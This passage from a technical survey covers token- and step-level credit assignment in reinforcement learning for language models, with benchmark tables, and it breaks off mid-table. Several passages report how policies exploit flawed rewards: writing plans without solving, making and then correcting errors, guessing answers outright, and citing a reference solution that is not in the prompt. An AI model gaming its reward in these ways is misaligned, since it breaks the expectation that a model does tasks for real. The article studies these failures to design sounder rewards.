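An implicit reward model can also score tokens that the policy didn't choose. Gao and colleagues use this in an algorithm called DistRL, which adds an update for every token to which the policy gives a probability of at least 0.1. In the Australian example, the policy could write "Sydney" and still receive an update that raises the probability of "Canberra", which starts at 0.3. If bad training pushes "Canberra" below the threshold, it no longer gets this extra update. On average only 1.33 tokens per position pass the threshold, so there is often no alternative to score.

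The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition and science problems. All methods except the starting point also use outcome labels.

| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, outcome labels only | PRIME | GRPO with prefix values | DistRL with prefix values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
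| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |

PRIME does worse than plain GRPO on both Llama models, so the gains from its original experiments don't hold for every model. The prefix-value model helps on all four models, but only slightly on the Llama ones.

Another ablation suggests that much of the gain comes from how the reward model updates during training. With DistRL on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the earlier implicit model with the prefix-value model raised the average from 14.7 to 15.4. Two changes to the online updates then raised it to 16.7. One gives more weight to whichever outcome is rarer for the problem, and the other adds the log-odds of the policy's success rate on that problem to the score before computing the loss.

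The second change also addresses the limit on implicit scores. On an easy problem, nearly every first token should get a high score, but their log-ratios can't all be high because their probabilities must add up to 1. Once the loss includes the problem's success rate, the log-ratio only has to represent how much better or worse a response is than usual for that problem.

Without either change, updating the reward model online was harmful. In a run with Llama-3.2-1B, its accuracy fell toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than one trained with a frozen reward model. Cui and colleagues had found online updates essential, but their filter also kept the numbers of right and wrong responses fairly balanced.

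### Adding up the steps or judging by the worst one

Another question is how to combine step scores into a judgment of the response. Yuan and colleagues add up log-ratios in training, but rank finished solutions by their worst step. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that training should use the worst step too. Their reward model is explicit and learned from human labels for each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward plus those of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues first multiply each step's reward $r_i$ by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

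$$w_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, only the worst step's reward remains. Steps before it share the blame, and steps after it get no credit or blame.

In one of their examples, a wrong solution has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. With plain sums, the planning steps get returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, so training makes them more likely even though the solution is wrong. With the weights and $\tau = 1$, every step's return is negative, and the first wrong step has the lowest, −0.32. In full training runs with sums, the policy learned to plan without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost immediately. The weighted version matched training on outcome labels after about 30% as many training steps. Wang and colleagues explain that adding up imperfect rewards also adds up their errors, which a policy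 can exploit.

The result doesn't apply directly to log-ratios. Correctness rates each step on its own, so ten sound steps add up to more than five, and a policy can earn reward by writing more of them. A log-ratio is supposed to measure how much a step changes the value, so the sum should give the total change from start to end, however many steps there are. PRIME sums log-ratios and doesn't collapse in this way, though its outcome rewards and online updates may also protect it. The argument for summing depends on the log-ratios actually tracking changes in value.

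Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, apply the worst-step idea to learning from outcome labels. After each step, their model estimates the probability $p_t$ that the solution so far contains an error. A solution is wrong if any step is wrong, so the largest $p_t$ is a natural prediction for the whole solution. Training with this prediction failed in practice because the model learned to evaluate only the last prefix, which contains the entire solution, and to give all the others a trivial value.

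Jia and colleagues instead use a weighted average that weights each $p_t$ in proportion to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$. If four prefixes have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, a plain average gives 0.50 and the maximum gives 0.90. The weighted average gives 0.65 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.89 with $\alpha = 0.2$. The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$. At that value, no prefix can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the method is closer to averaging than its name suggests.

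| Method | ProcessBench F1, Llama-3.2-3B | ProcessBench F1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Choosing answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Implicit process reward model | 30.9 | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Jia and colleagues | 37.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |

The implicit model again beats Math-Shepherd at locating errors, but here it is worse at choosing answers, and slightly worse than a majority vote (50.2%). Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite. The difference may be due to the training solutions, which Yuan and colleagues took from the reward model's own base model and Jia and colleagues took from a public dataset written by other models. The new method isn't better everywhere. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems within ProcessBench, its F1 was 19.9, compared with 25.1 for the 7-billion-parameter implicit model.

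Part of the new method's advantage may come from its separate output layer, which makes it an explicit reward model. Another experiment varied only how the scores were combined, using Qwen3-4B and human-checked labels of whether each solution contained any error. Unlike ordinary outcome labels, these do not count a solution as right if it reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. The weighted average with $\alpha = 0.2$ located errors better than a plain average and came close to a model trained on labels for every step.

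## Scoring reasoning by the likelihood of a known answer

Correct answers in a dataset can be used to score a model's reasoning, as well as to produce outcome labels. The reward can be the probability of the known answer when it is placed after the reasoning, or a quantity computed from that probability. Unlike a reward for confidence alone, this reward falls when the reasoning makes the model more confident in a wrong answer.

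The method needs neither a program nor a second model to judge responses, so researchers can use it in subjects such as law and chemistry, where answers are often free text.

### Three forms of the reward

VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues' *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), rewards reasoning $z$ by $\pi(a \mid x, z)$, the probability of the known answer $a$ given the question $x$ and that reasoning. If only one wording counts as correct and earns a reward of 1, this probability equals the average outcome reward over answers sampled after $z$. Using it directly removes the noise of sampling answers. It can also rank passages that usually lead to wrong answers. If two passages give the correct answer probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, both will usually get an outcome reward of 0, but VeriFree gives the second a higher reward.

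Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. Their method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a separate verifier model raised it to 65.9%. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models, the two methods' scores were within half a point of each other.

They kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, to improve the data's quality and reduce its size. The limit also avoids a problem with this reward that arises because the probability of a long answer is tiny even when every token is likely. The table shows a 200-token answer before and after better reasoning raises each token's probability from 0.80 to 0.85.

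| Reward | Tokens at 0.80 | Tokens at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | $4 \times 10^{-20}$ | $8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Log-probability of the answer | −44.6 | −32.5 |

The better reasoning raises the first reward by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is too little to train on. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group, as GRPO does, could restore the scale, but the most probable response would then get nearly all the credit.

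*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the average token probability instead. In the paper's example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. In the paper's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for VeriFree and 40.9% before training. Replacing the average with the likelihood of the whole answer lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the 41.4% the model scored before training.

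Averaging token probabilities dilutes the effect of the reasoning when few tokens depend on it, though. If the reference answer has 100 tokens and only "Canberra" depends on the reasoning, raising that token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9 adds 0.009 to the average token probability but 4.5 to the answer's log-probability.

The choice of reward also changes how training treats the answer itself. The reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, so the update has two parts:

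$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[R(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + w(z)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid x, z)\big]$$

The first part makes well-rewarded reasoning more likely, and the second makes the known answer more likely given the reasoning. In VeriFree, the second part has weight $w(z)$ equal to the answer's probability, so its update is small after poor reasoning. With a log-probability reward, the weight is always 1, so the second part is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the answer.

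### The Meta comparison

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared these rewards directly in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (February 2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), two datasets with short, checkable answers. The baseline was reinforcement learning with a reward for exactly matching the reference answer. The table compares this baseline with log-probability rewards, using 32 samples per question.

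| Model and dataset | Greedy accuracy: exact match | Greedy accuracy: log-prob. | Sampled accuracy: exact match | Sampled accuracy: log-prob. | Perplexity: exact match | Perplexity: log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 34.7 | 13.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 44.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 25.8 | 34.9 | 1.8 |

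Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it always picks the most probable token, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it samples tokens at a temperature of 1. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of the correct answer's average log-probability per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 2.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.45, and a perplexity of 13.9 corresponds to 0.07.

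With greedy decoding, log-probability rewards matched or beat the exact-match reward, but with sampling they scored 7 to 13 points lower. Group size also affected the results. With four samples per question, log-probability rewards were slightly behind in three of the four greedy comparisons. The probability and average-probability rewards had similar greedy accuracy, so RLPR's large lead over VeriFree did not reappear here.

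Rewarding the log-probability of the correct answer instead of its probability can leave greedy accuracy unchanged, lower sampled accuracy and improve perplexity. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the answer is A for 60% of questions and B for the rest, and a model can't tell which are which. To maximize the average probability of the correct answer, the model should always answer A. To maximize the average log-probability, it should give A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Greedy decoding picks A under both policies and is right 60% of the time. Sampling is right 60% of the time under the first policy, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% under the second. But the first policy gives the correct answer zero probability on 40% of the questions, so its perplexity is infinite.

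Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds about 0.01 to a probability reward, but 4.6 to a log-probability reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that models trained on log-probability keep some probability on every plausible answer, so they make fewer confident errors.

### Long answers without a verifier

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also used two datasets with long answers that no program can check, each with about 50,000 training examples. Alpaca contains general instructions and responses, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, without any reasoning. The table shows perplexity, except for the last column, which shows the average length of the reasoning before and after training on log-probability.

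| Model and dataset | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Log-probability | Average probability | Probability | Reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.62 | 474 to 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 3.27 | 226 to 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.59 | 4.84 | 134 to 14 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.46 | 3.66 | 84 to 17 |

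Training with plain probability rewards produced no improvement on proofs, as the arithmetic predicts. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen only slightly better. Training with log-probability rewards matched supervised fine-tuning because the two methods had become nearly the same. The models had stopped reasoning (the remaining tokens include formatting), so only the part of the update that trains the answer was left.

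Training favored short reasoning partly because longer reasoning initially went with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. Penalties for short reasoning, or for moving away from the original model, preserved the reasoning but worsened the results. When the model was first trained to answer after its own reasoning, it kept 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning, but its perplexity only matched that of fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study beat fine-tuning with a related reward after about ten times as much training. Their own test measures only how well a model predicts one reference text, so a better proof in different words would not lower the perplexity.

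### Credit for each step

The known answer can also be placed after each step of the reasoning. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, define the credit for step $k$ as the change in the answer's log-likelihood:

$$C_k = \log \pi(a \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \log \pi(a \mid x, z_{<k})$$

The intermediate log-likelihoods cancel, so the credits add up to the total change:

$$\sum_{k} C_k = \log \pi(a \mid x, z) - \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

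Here is an invented solution to the Australian question, with a persuasive wrong step in the middle.

| Text so far ends with | Probability of Canberra | Log-likelihood | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.30 | −1.20 | |
| "The capital isn't the largest city." | 0.60 | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| "But the government must sit near the main port, which is Sydney." | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.79 |
| "No, Parliament is inland, in a purpose-built city." | 0.60 | −0.51 | +1.79 |

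The credits sum to +0.69, which is log(0.60/0.30). The wrong step gets a penalty even though the solution recovers. The correction gets more credit than the first step, but only because it undoes an error.

An algorithm that rewarded rises and ignored falls would give this solution 2.48, and a policy could earn more by making mistakes and then fixing them. If each step's return includes all later credits, the wrong step's return is zero, because the correction's credit cancels its own. *PACR* discounts later credits, which leaves the wrong step with a small penalty. It then rescales each step's return to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the returns of the same-numbered step in other responses.

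Yoon and colleagues found that correct solutions had a larger share of steps with positive credit than incorrect ones. Correct solutions that GPT-5 labeled coherent also had a larger share of these steps than those it labeled spurious. In one example, the step that introduced the key formula for a cubic equation had a credit of +4.83, meaning it made the answer about 125 times more probable.

Adding step credit to the usual outcome reward during training raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 3.0 points for three Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the largest model, nearly all of the gain came from the 30 questions of AIME 2024. When the algorithm could also penalize steps with below-average returns, accuracy rose faster at first but leveled off sooner.

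*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses similar credits to shorten reasoning. Its method, SWAP, credits a step only for raising the answer's average log-probability above its previous best. In the example, the correction would earn nothing because it only restores the earlier level. This removes the incentive to make mistakes and fix them, but it also undervalues real corrections. When a correct response is too long, SWAP puts most of the length penalty on the steps that helped least. It cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 56% while accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. Only 4% of steps had a gain above 0.5, which agrees with the earlier evidence that few steps matter.

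The same credit can be computed for agents, per turn instead of per step. *CIGPO* (2026) computes it with a frozen model, while *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) uses the policy's own probabilities.

This credit measures how likely the model would be to give the answer if it had to stop reasoning at that point, whereas the advantage that *VinePPO* estimates depends on what happens if the model continues. Setting up the right equation may greatly improve the chance of eventual success without making the final number any easier to guess. Such a step gets little credit, and the routine calculation that follows gets a lot.

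### Answers the model already expects

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 before any reasoning, even irrelevant reasoning will usually score well. Yu and colleagues therefore subtract the answer's score without reasoning and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Removing this correction lowered RLPR's accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva.

The amount subtracted is the same for every response to a question, so it cancels when an algorithm compares responses within a group. Only the lower limit affects that comparison, because it gives zero to all reasoning that reduces the answer's probability. RLPR deals with the problem more directly by dropping questions whose rewards hardly vary.

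Long reasoning can cause a similar loss of signal. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration* (2026) reports that the answer's probability often settles into a narrow range as reasoning gets longer, so the reward no longer distinguishes good reasoning from bad. Its method selects questions less prone to this narrowing and penalizes unnecessary length when the narrowing occurs. The method beat the best earlier one of this kind by up to 4.0% on six of seven benchmarks.

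Most tokens in a long answer may be predictable regardless of the reasoning. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) gives more weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between samples of reasoning, so "Canberra" should get more weight than the rest of its sentence.

### Reasoning that states the answer without supporting it

The policy doesn't see the answer while it writes, so it can't copy it, but a lucky guess such as "It's obviously Canberra" can raise the answer's likelihood, and so the reward, as much as a sound argument can. *OPERA* (2026) limits what a single step can gain by counting only whether a moment of self-reflection raises the reference answer's likelihood, not by how much.

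The reasoning can even contradict the answer. Zhou and colleagues describe a solution that arrives at 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. A log-probability reward still trains the model to write 6 after that solution, because the answer's part of the update has a weight of 1. They suspect that this teaches poor reasoning and that VeriFree's smaller weight limits the damage. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the Meta results show no general loss of greedy accuracy from log-probability rewards.

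The scoring model also receives the question, so it may assign the answer a high probability regardless of the reasoning. In *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the policy reads a passage and writes reasoning about the next word. A frozen model then receives only the reasoning, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the word's first token. A clue from the passage can therefore affect the reward only if it appears in the reasoning.

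A policy could still earn the reward by naming the word it predicts as most likely. After a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital, both "nurse" and "doctor" are likely. The full method therefore subtracts a penalty when the scorer's predictions based on the reasoning differ too much from those based on the passage. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 45,000 examples. They then tested whether the models handle ambiguous references correctly and how often the models give only one definition for a word with several meanings.

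| Training | Ambiguous references: Qwen | Ambiguous references: Llama | Only one meaning: Qwen | Only one meaning: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 14.1 | 48.2 | 28.2 |
| Likelihood gain, scorer sees the passage | 15.4 | 15.9 | 61.1 | 28.2 |
| BOW without the penalty | 50.7 | 21.2 | 44.4 | 8.6 |
| BOW with the penalty | 78.9 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 7.4 |

Higher is better in the first two columns and lower in the last two. Hiding the passage improved results on both tests, and adding the penalty improved them further. Average accuracy on ten general reasoning benchmarks changed little, from 69.7% to 70.8% for Qwen and from 67.1% to 67.4% for Llama.

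BOW makes the score depend on the reasoning, but not necessarily on whether the reasoning is sound. A scorer given only "The answer is Canberra" will still assign Canberra a high probability. The penalty suits next-word prediction, where several continuations are reasonable, but would suit questions with one correct answer poorly. If the scorer initially assigns Sydney a higher probability, good reasoning should change its prediction, and the penalty would discourage that change.

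### Correct answers in different words

Suppose the reference is "Canberra", and the reasoning leads the model to answer "It's Canberra" with a probability of 0.9. VeriFree's reward is then at most 0.1, although the model is nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding equivalent correct answers to a mathematics dataset, and accuracy improved only slightly. Mathematical answers are short and have few common forms, so the test probably understates the problem for free-text answers.

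RLPR's average is less sensitive to a single unexpected word. Yu and colleagues had people mark responses as right or wrong, then measured how often each reward scored a right response above a wrong one. On the general questions, of which there were only 50, a rule-based checker did this 61% of the time and a trained verifier 69%, where chance is 50%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such rewards, puts RLPR at about 90% but says that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

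*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) addresses differences in wording more directly. The model generates an answer, and the reward is the expected probability of the reference answer given the generated one. After answering "It's Canberra", the model should also assign a high probability to "Canberra", so the paraphrase earns credit. The reward still depends on the model's own probabilities, so a wrong answer could earn credit if the model treats it as interchangeable with the reference.

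## Token credit from a model that has been shown the answer

A known answer can be placed before a response as well as after it. The model first writes the response without help, then rescores the same text with a prompt that also contains the answer, a worked solution or an error message. A token that becomes much less probable when the prompt includes the solution may be the mistake. Researchers call the model with the extra information the teacher and the model without it the student, although they usually share the same or nearly the same weights. Training the student to match the teacher is called self-distillation.

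For a problem $x$ and extra information $c$, the credit for token $y_t$ is

$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This log-ratio compares the same model's token probabilities with and without the answer in the prompt, whereas the log-ratio in DPO compares two models on the same prompt. It needs no preference data or separately trained reward model.

### How SDPO works

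Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Each iteration has four steps.

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a problem.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as a runtime error or a failed test. If it returns only marks of right and wrong, a correct response from the group serves as the feedback.
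3. The policy processes each original response again, after a prompt that contains the problem, the feedback and an instruction to solve the problem correctly. It generates no new text, so this step takes little time.
4. An update moves the policy's ordinary predictions toward the informed ones at every position.

The loss in the last step is the KL divergence from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's. Its gradient has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement learning update, with the log-ratio as the advantage. SDPO computes this advantage for the 100 most probable tokens at each position, including those the policy didn't write. In the Australian example, showing the teacher the answer gave Sydney a log-ratio of −3.40. If showing the answer also raises the probability of Canberra from 0.3 to 0.97, Canberra has an advantage of +1.17, so training on a response that contains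 Sydney can directly make the policy more likely to write Canberra. GRPO, by contrast, gets no training signal from a group in which every response gives Sydney as the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. After the feedback "Don't include n", the negative scores fall on the part of the code that sets the end of the range, and most other tokens score close to zero.

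When a response is correct, SDPO puts that response into the teacher's prompt as the solution. The teacher can then copy it, which probably raises the probability of nearly every token, important or not. On correct responses, SDPO may therefore behave much like a reward for the whole response.

The teacher also has to change slowly. When it used the policy's current weights, training eventually diverged, and accuracy on a programming benchmark never rose above 36.1%. With a moving average of past weights, accuracy reached 49.3%.

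### SDPO's results

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The table shows the best accuracy reached within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: GRPO | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Olmo3-7B: GRPO | Olmo3-7B: SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
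| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO won seven of the ten comparisons, but chemistry with Olmo accounts for about 70% of its total lead. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems with detailed error messages, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many responses. Training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, and half of the evaluation tests also supplied feedback during training, so this result is weak evidence of how well SDPO works on new problems.

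To find out how much dividing credit among tokens matters, the researchers compared three versions of SDPO. The full version scores 100 candidate tokens at each position, the second scores only the most probable one, and the third gives every token the same advantage by averaging the credit over the whole response. Accuracy fell in that order, but even the third version clearly beat GRPO. Part of SDPO's gain therefore comes from the information in the feedback, and the rest from how SDPO divides credit among tokens.

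The benefit depends on how well the model can use feedback. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin on the bigger Qwen3 models and a small margin on the smallest, but it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages with a weight of 0.9 helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model considerably but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased, meaning that the updates they produce don't average out to the one that would raise expected reward.

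### When the log-ratio is the right credit

There is a case in which such a log-ratio is correct. Take all the responses that the policy might write from a state $s$, and sort them into successes ($R=1$) and failures ($R=0$). Let $q_1(v \mid s)$ be the probability that the next token is $v$ among the successes, and $q_0(v \mid s)$ the same among the failures. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{q_1(v \mid s)}{q_0(v \mid s)} = \frac{P(R=1 \mid s,v)}{P(R=0 \mid s,v)} \cdot \frac{P(R=0 \mid s)}{P(R=1 \mid s)}$$

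The first fraction on the right is the odds of success after writing $v$, and the second is one over the odds before. Let $p$ be the chance of success before the token and $p_v$ the chance after it. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a difference:

$$\log q_1(v \mid s) - \log q_0(v \mid s) = \log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The log-ratio is how much the token changes the log-odds of success. This is a form of hindsight credit assignment, the 2019 idea of judging an action by how much more likely it looks once the outcome is known.

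Suppose that half of all responses from some state succeed, that the policy writes a certain token 30% of the time, and that 80% of the responses with this token succeed. Of 100 responses, 30 contain the token, and 24 of these succeed while 6 fail. The token therefore appears in 24 of the 50 successes and 6 of the 50 failures, so it is 4 times as common in successes, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The change in log-odds is the same, from 0 at a success rate of 0.5 to 1.39 at a success rate of 0.8.

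SDPO has no failure distribution, and compares the informed prediction with the ordinary one. If the informed prediction were exactly $q_1$, the credit would take a different form, based on the ratio $q_1(v \mid s)/\pi(v \mid s)$. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) shows that this ratio equals the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it. The table compares the two versions with the ordinary advantage.

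| Chance of success, before and after the token | Advantage | Success against failure | Success against ordinary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.80 | +0.30 | +1.39 | +0.47 |
| 0.50 to 0.20 | −0.30 | −1.39 | −0.92 |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | +0.03 | +1.42 | +1.39 |

Both log-ratios correctly rank the possible next tokens at any one state, but their sizes are unreliable for comparing tokens across states. The last token in the table adds only 3 percentage points, yet it gets at least as much credit as the first, which adds 30.

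### Why a hint is different from success

The derivation requires the true distribution of successful responses. A model given "the correct answer is 204" predicts the text that usually follows such a prompt, which may have a different distribution.

Showing the model only the answer often changes its token probabilities very little. Li, Hong and Lan measured the average size of the log-ratio in Qwen3-8B's responses. It was 0.90 and 0.53 on two mathematics benchmarks where the prompt included a worked solution, but only 0.039 on AIME, where the prompt included just the answer. Most of that small effect came near the end of the response, around the model's own answer. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so on average it can supply at most ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information about the entire response, or 0.014 per token over 500 tokens.

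Their alternative, hindsight self-distillation, also gives the teacher a successful response from the same group. On AIME, it beat GRPO by more than five points with both an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model. The log-ratio is largest where a failed response first departs from the successful one. But two sampled responses often diverge over a harmless choice of words long before a mistake appears in either, so a single comparison can penalize the wrong token. Comparing against many successful responses should average out these differences.

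A full solution creates the opposite difficulty, because it contains information that the student can't infer from the problem. Suppose a problem has two equally good methods, and reference solutions use each half the time. The teacher is shown a solution and gives a probability near 1 to the method used there. The student isn't shown the solution, so the best it can do is give each method 0.5, which leaves a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 however long training continues. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the loss can't fall below the mutual information between the next token and the hidden solution, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other.

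Individual updates keep pushing the student toward details of particular solutions even after it has reached this limit. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under plain self-distillation peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The trained model also began to cite a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt.

### The Salesforce study

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), Nguyen, Liu and colleagues at Salesforce directly tested whether this credit tracks success. They trained gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems and evaluated it on AIME 2025.

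The researchers tried to approximate both distributions in the Bayes formula. A separate language model read each response, the reference solution and the verdict on the answer, then wrote one helpful hint and one plausible but wrong hint. Each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful hint minus its log-probability given the wrong one. They centered these scores by subtracting the policy's average score at each position, then averaged the results over the response.

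They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Hints | AUC |
|---|---|
| As used in training | 0.505 |
| Written about the response being scored | 0.588 |
| Written about another response to the same problem, with some values hidden | 0.512 |
| Written about another response, with right and wrong facts | 0.416 |

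The score used in training was at chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.483 to 0.524. After adjustment for response length, its AUC was 0.474. The second row looks better, but a hint written about a response may simply match that response's wording, whether or not the response is right. Using hints about other responses removes this problem, and the advantage disappeared too. (The last score's AUC rose to 0.587 when the comparison was limited to responses to the same problem, so its relation to correctness wasn't stable.)

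The hints contained useful information, since a language model given the same material picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases. But the trained model's token probabilities didn't reflect this information.

Comparing the helpful hint with no hint showed the mismatch even more clearly. If the hinted model followed the distribution of successful responses, the token scores of every right response would add up to ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the policy's chance of solving the problem. That total can't be negative, but in two of the study's runs, the scores added up to a negative number for more than 99% of right responses and about as many wrong ones. Part of the shortfall may arise because an earlier version of the model did the scoring.

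Nguyen and colleagues then trained the model with the two-hint score in five ways, each time in addition to the outcome reward.

| Training | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 64.2 |
| Plus token score, reduced where the model is confident | 33.9 |
| Plus token score, with extreme log-ratios capped | 27.5 |
| Plus token score, with both changes | 30.0 |
| Plus token score and a full KL correction | 24.2 |
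| Plus token score and a partial KL correction | 25.0 |

Every version lost at least 30 points. The researchers ran each one only once, on a competition with 30 questions, but the differences are far larger than the margins of error.

The models trained on token scores completed at least 95.8% of their responses, so unfinished answers don't explain their losses. The outcome-only model reached the length limit on 23% of its responses. It probably reasoned for longer, which suggests that the token scores discouraged useful exploration. In a separate run, the 10% of positions where the model was most uncertain received 57% to 71% of the total token credit, counting positive and negative credit alike. A noisy score does the most damage at these positions, because the policy's choices are easy to change there.

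The result was very different when Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO on biology questions from SciKnowEval. The hint was just "The correct answer is" followed by the answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC | AUC after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reasoning trace | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.924 | 0.751 |
| With a reasoning trace | 26.3 | 54.3 | 0.813 | 0.626 |

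Nguyen and colleagues conclude that self-distillation can work when the score separates right from wrong responses, and recommend checking this first. But the two experiments differ in model, subject, hint and training loss, so AUC is only one possible reason their results differ. The biology experiment also has no outcome-only run for comparison, and biology is the science subject where Hübotter and colleagues found SDPO slightly worse than GRPO.

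### Is separating right from wrong a necessary check?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a score which can't separate right responses from wrong ones can't be ranking individual tokens correctly either. Their own first proposition makes this doubtful. It states that a score $d$ is ideal for training if, at every state,

$$d(s,v) = \omega_0(s) + \omega_1(s)\,Q(s,v), \qquad \omega_1(s) > 0$$

where $Q(s,v)$ is the expected reward after writing $v$. The offset $\omega_0$ and the scale $\omega_1$ can differ from state to state. An offset doesn't change which token is best at a state, but it does change the total for every response that passes through that state.

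Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, 80% of responses succeed after A and 20% after B, and the second token determines whether the response succeeds. We score each token by its true advantage, then subtract 2 from the second token's score whenever the first token is A.

| Response | Share of responses | Outcome | Total of true advantages | Total with the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
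| A, then a good token | 40% | Right | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| A, then a bad token | 10% | Wrong | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| B, then a good token | 10% | Right | +0.5 | +0.5 |
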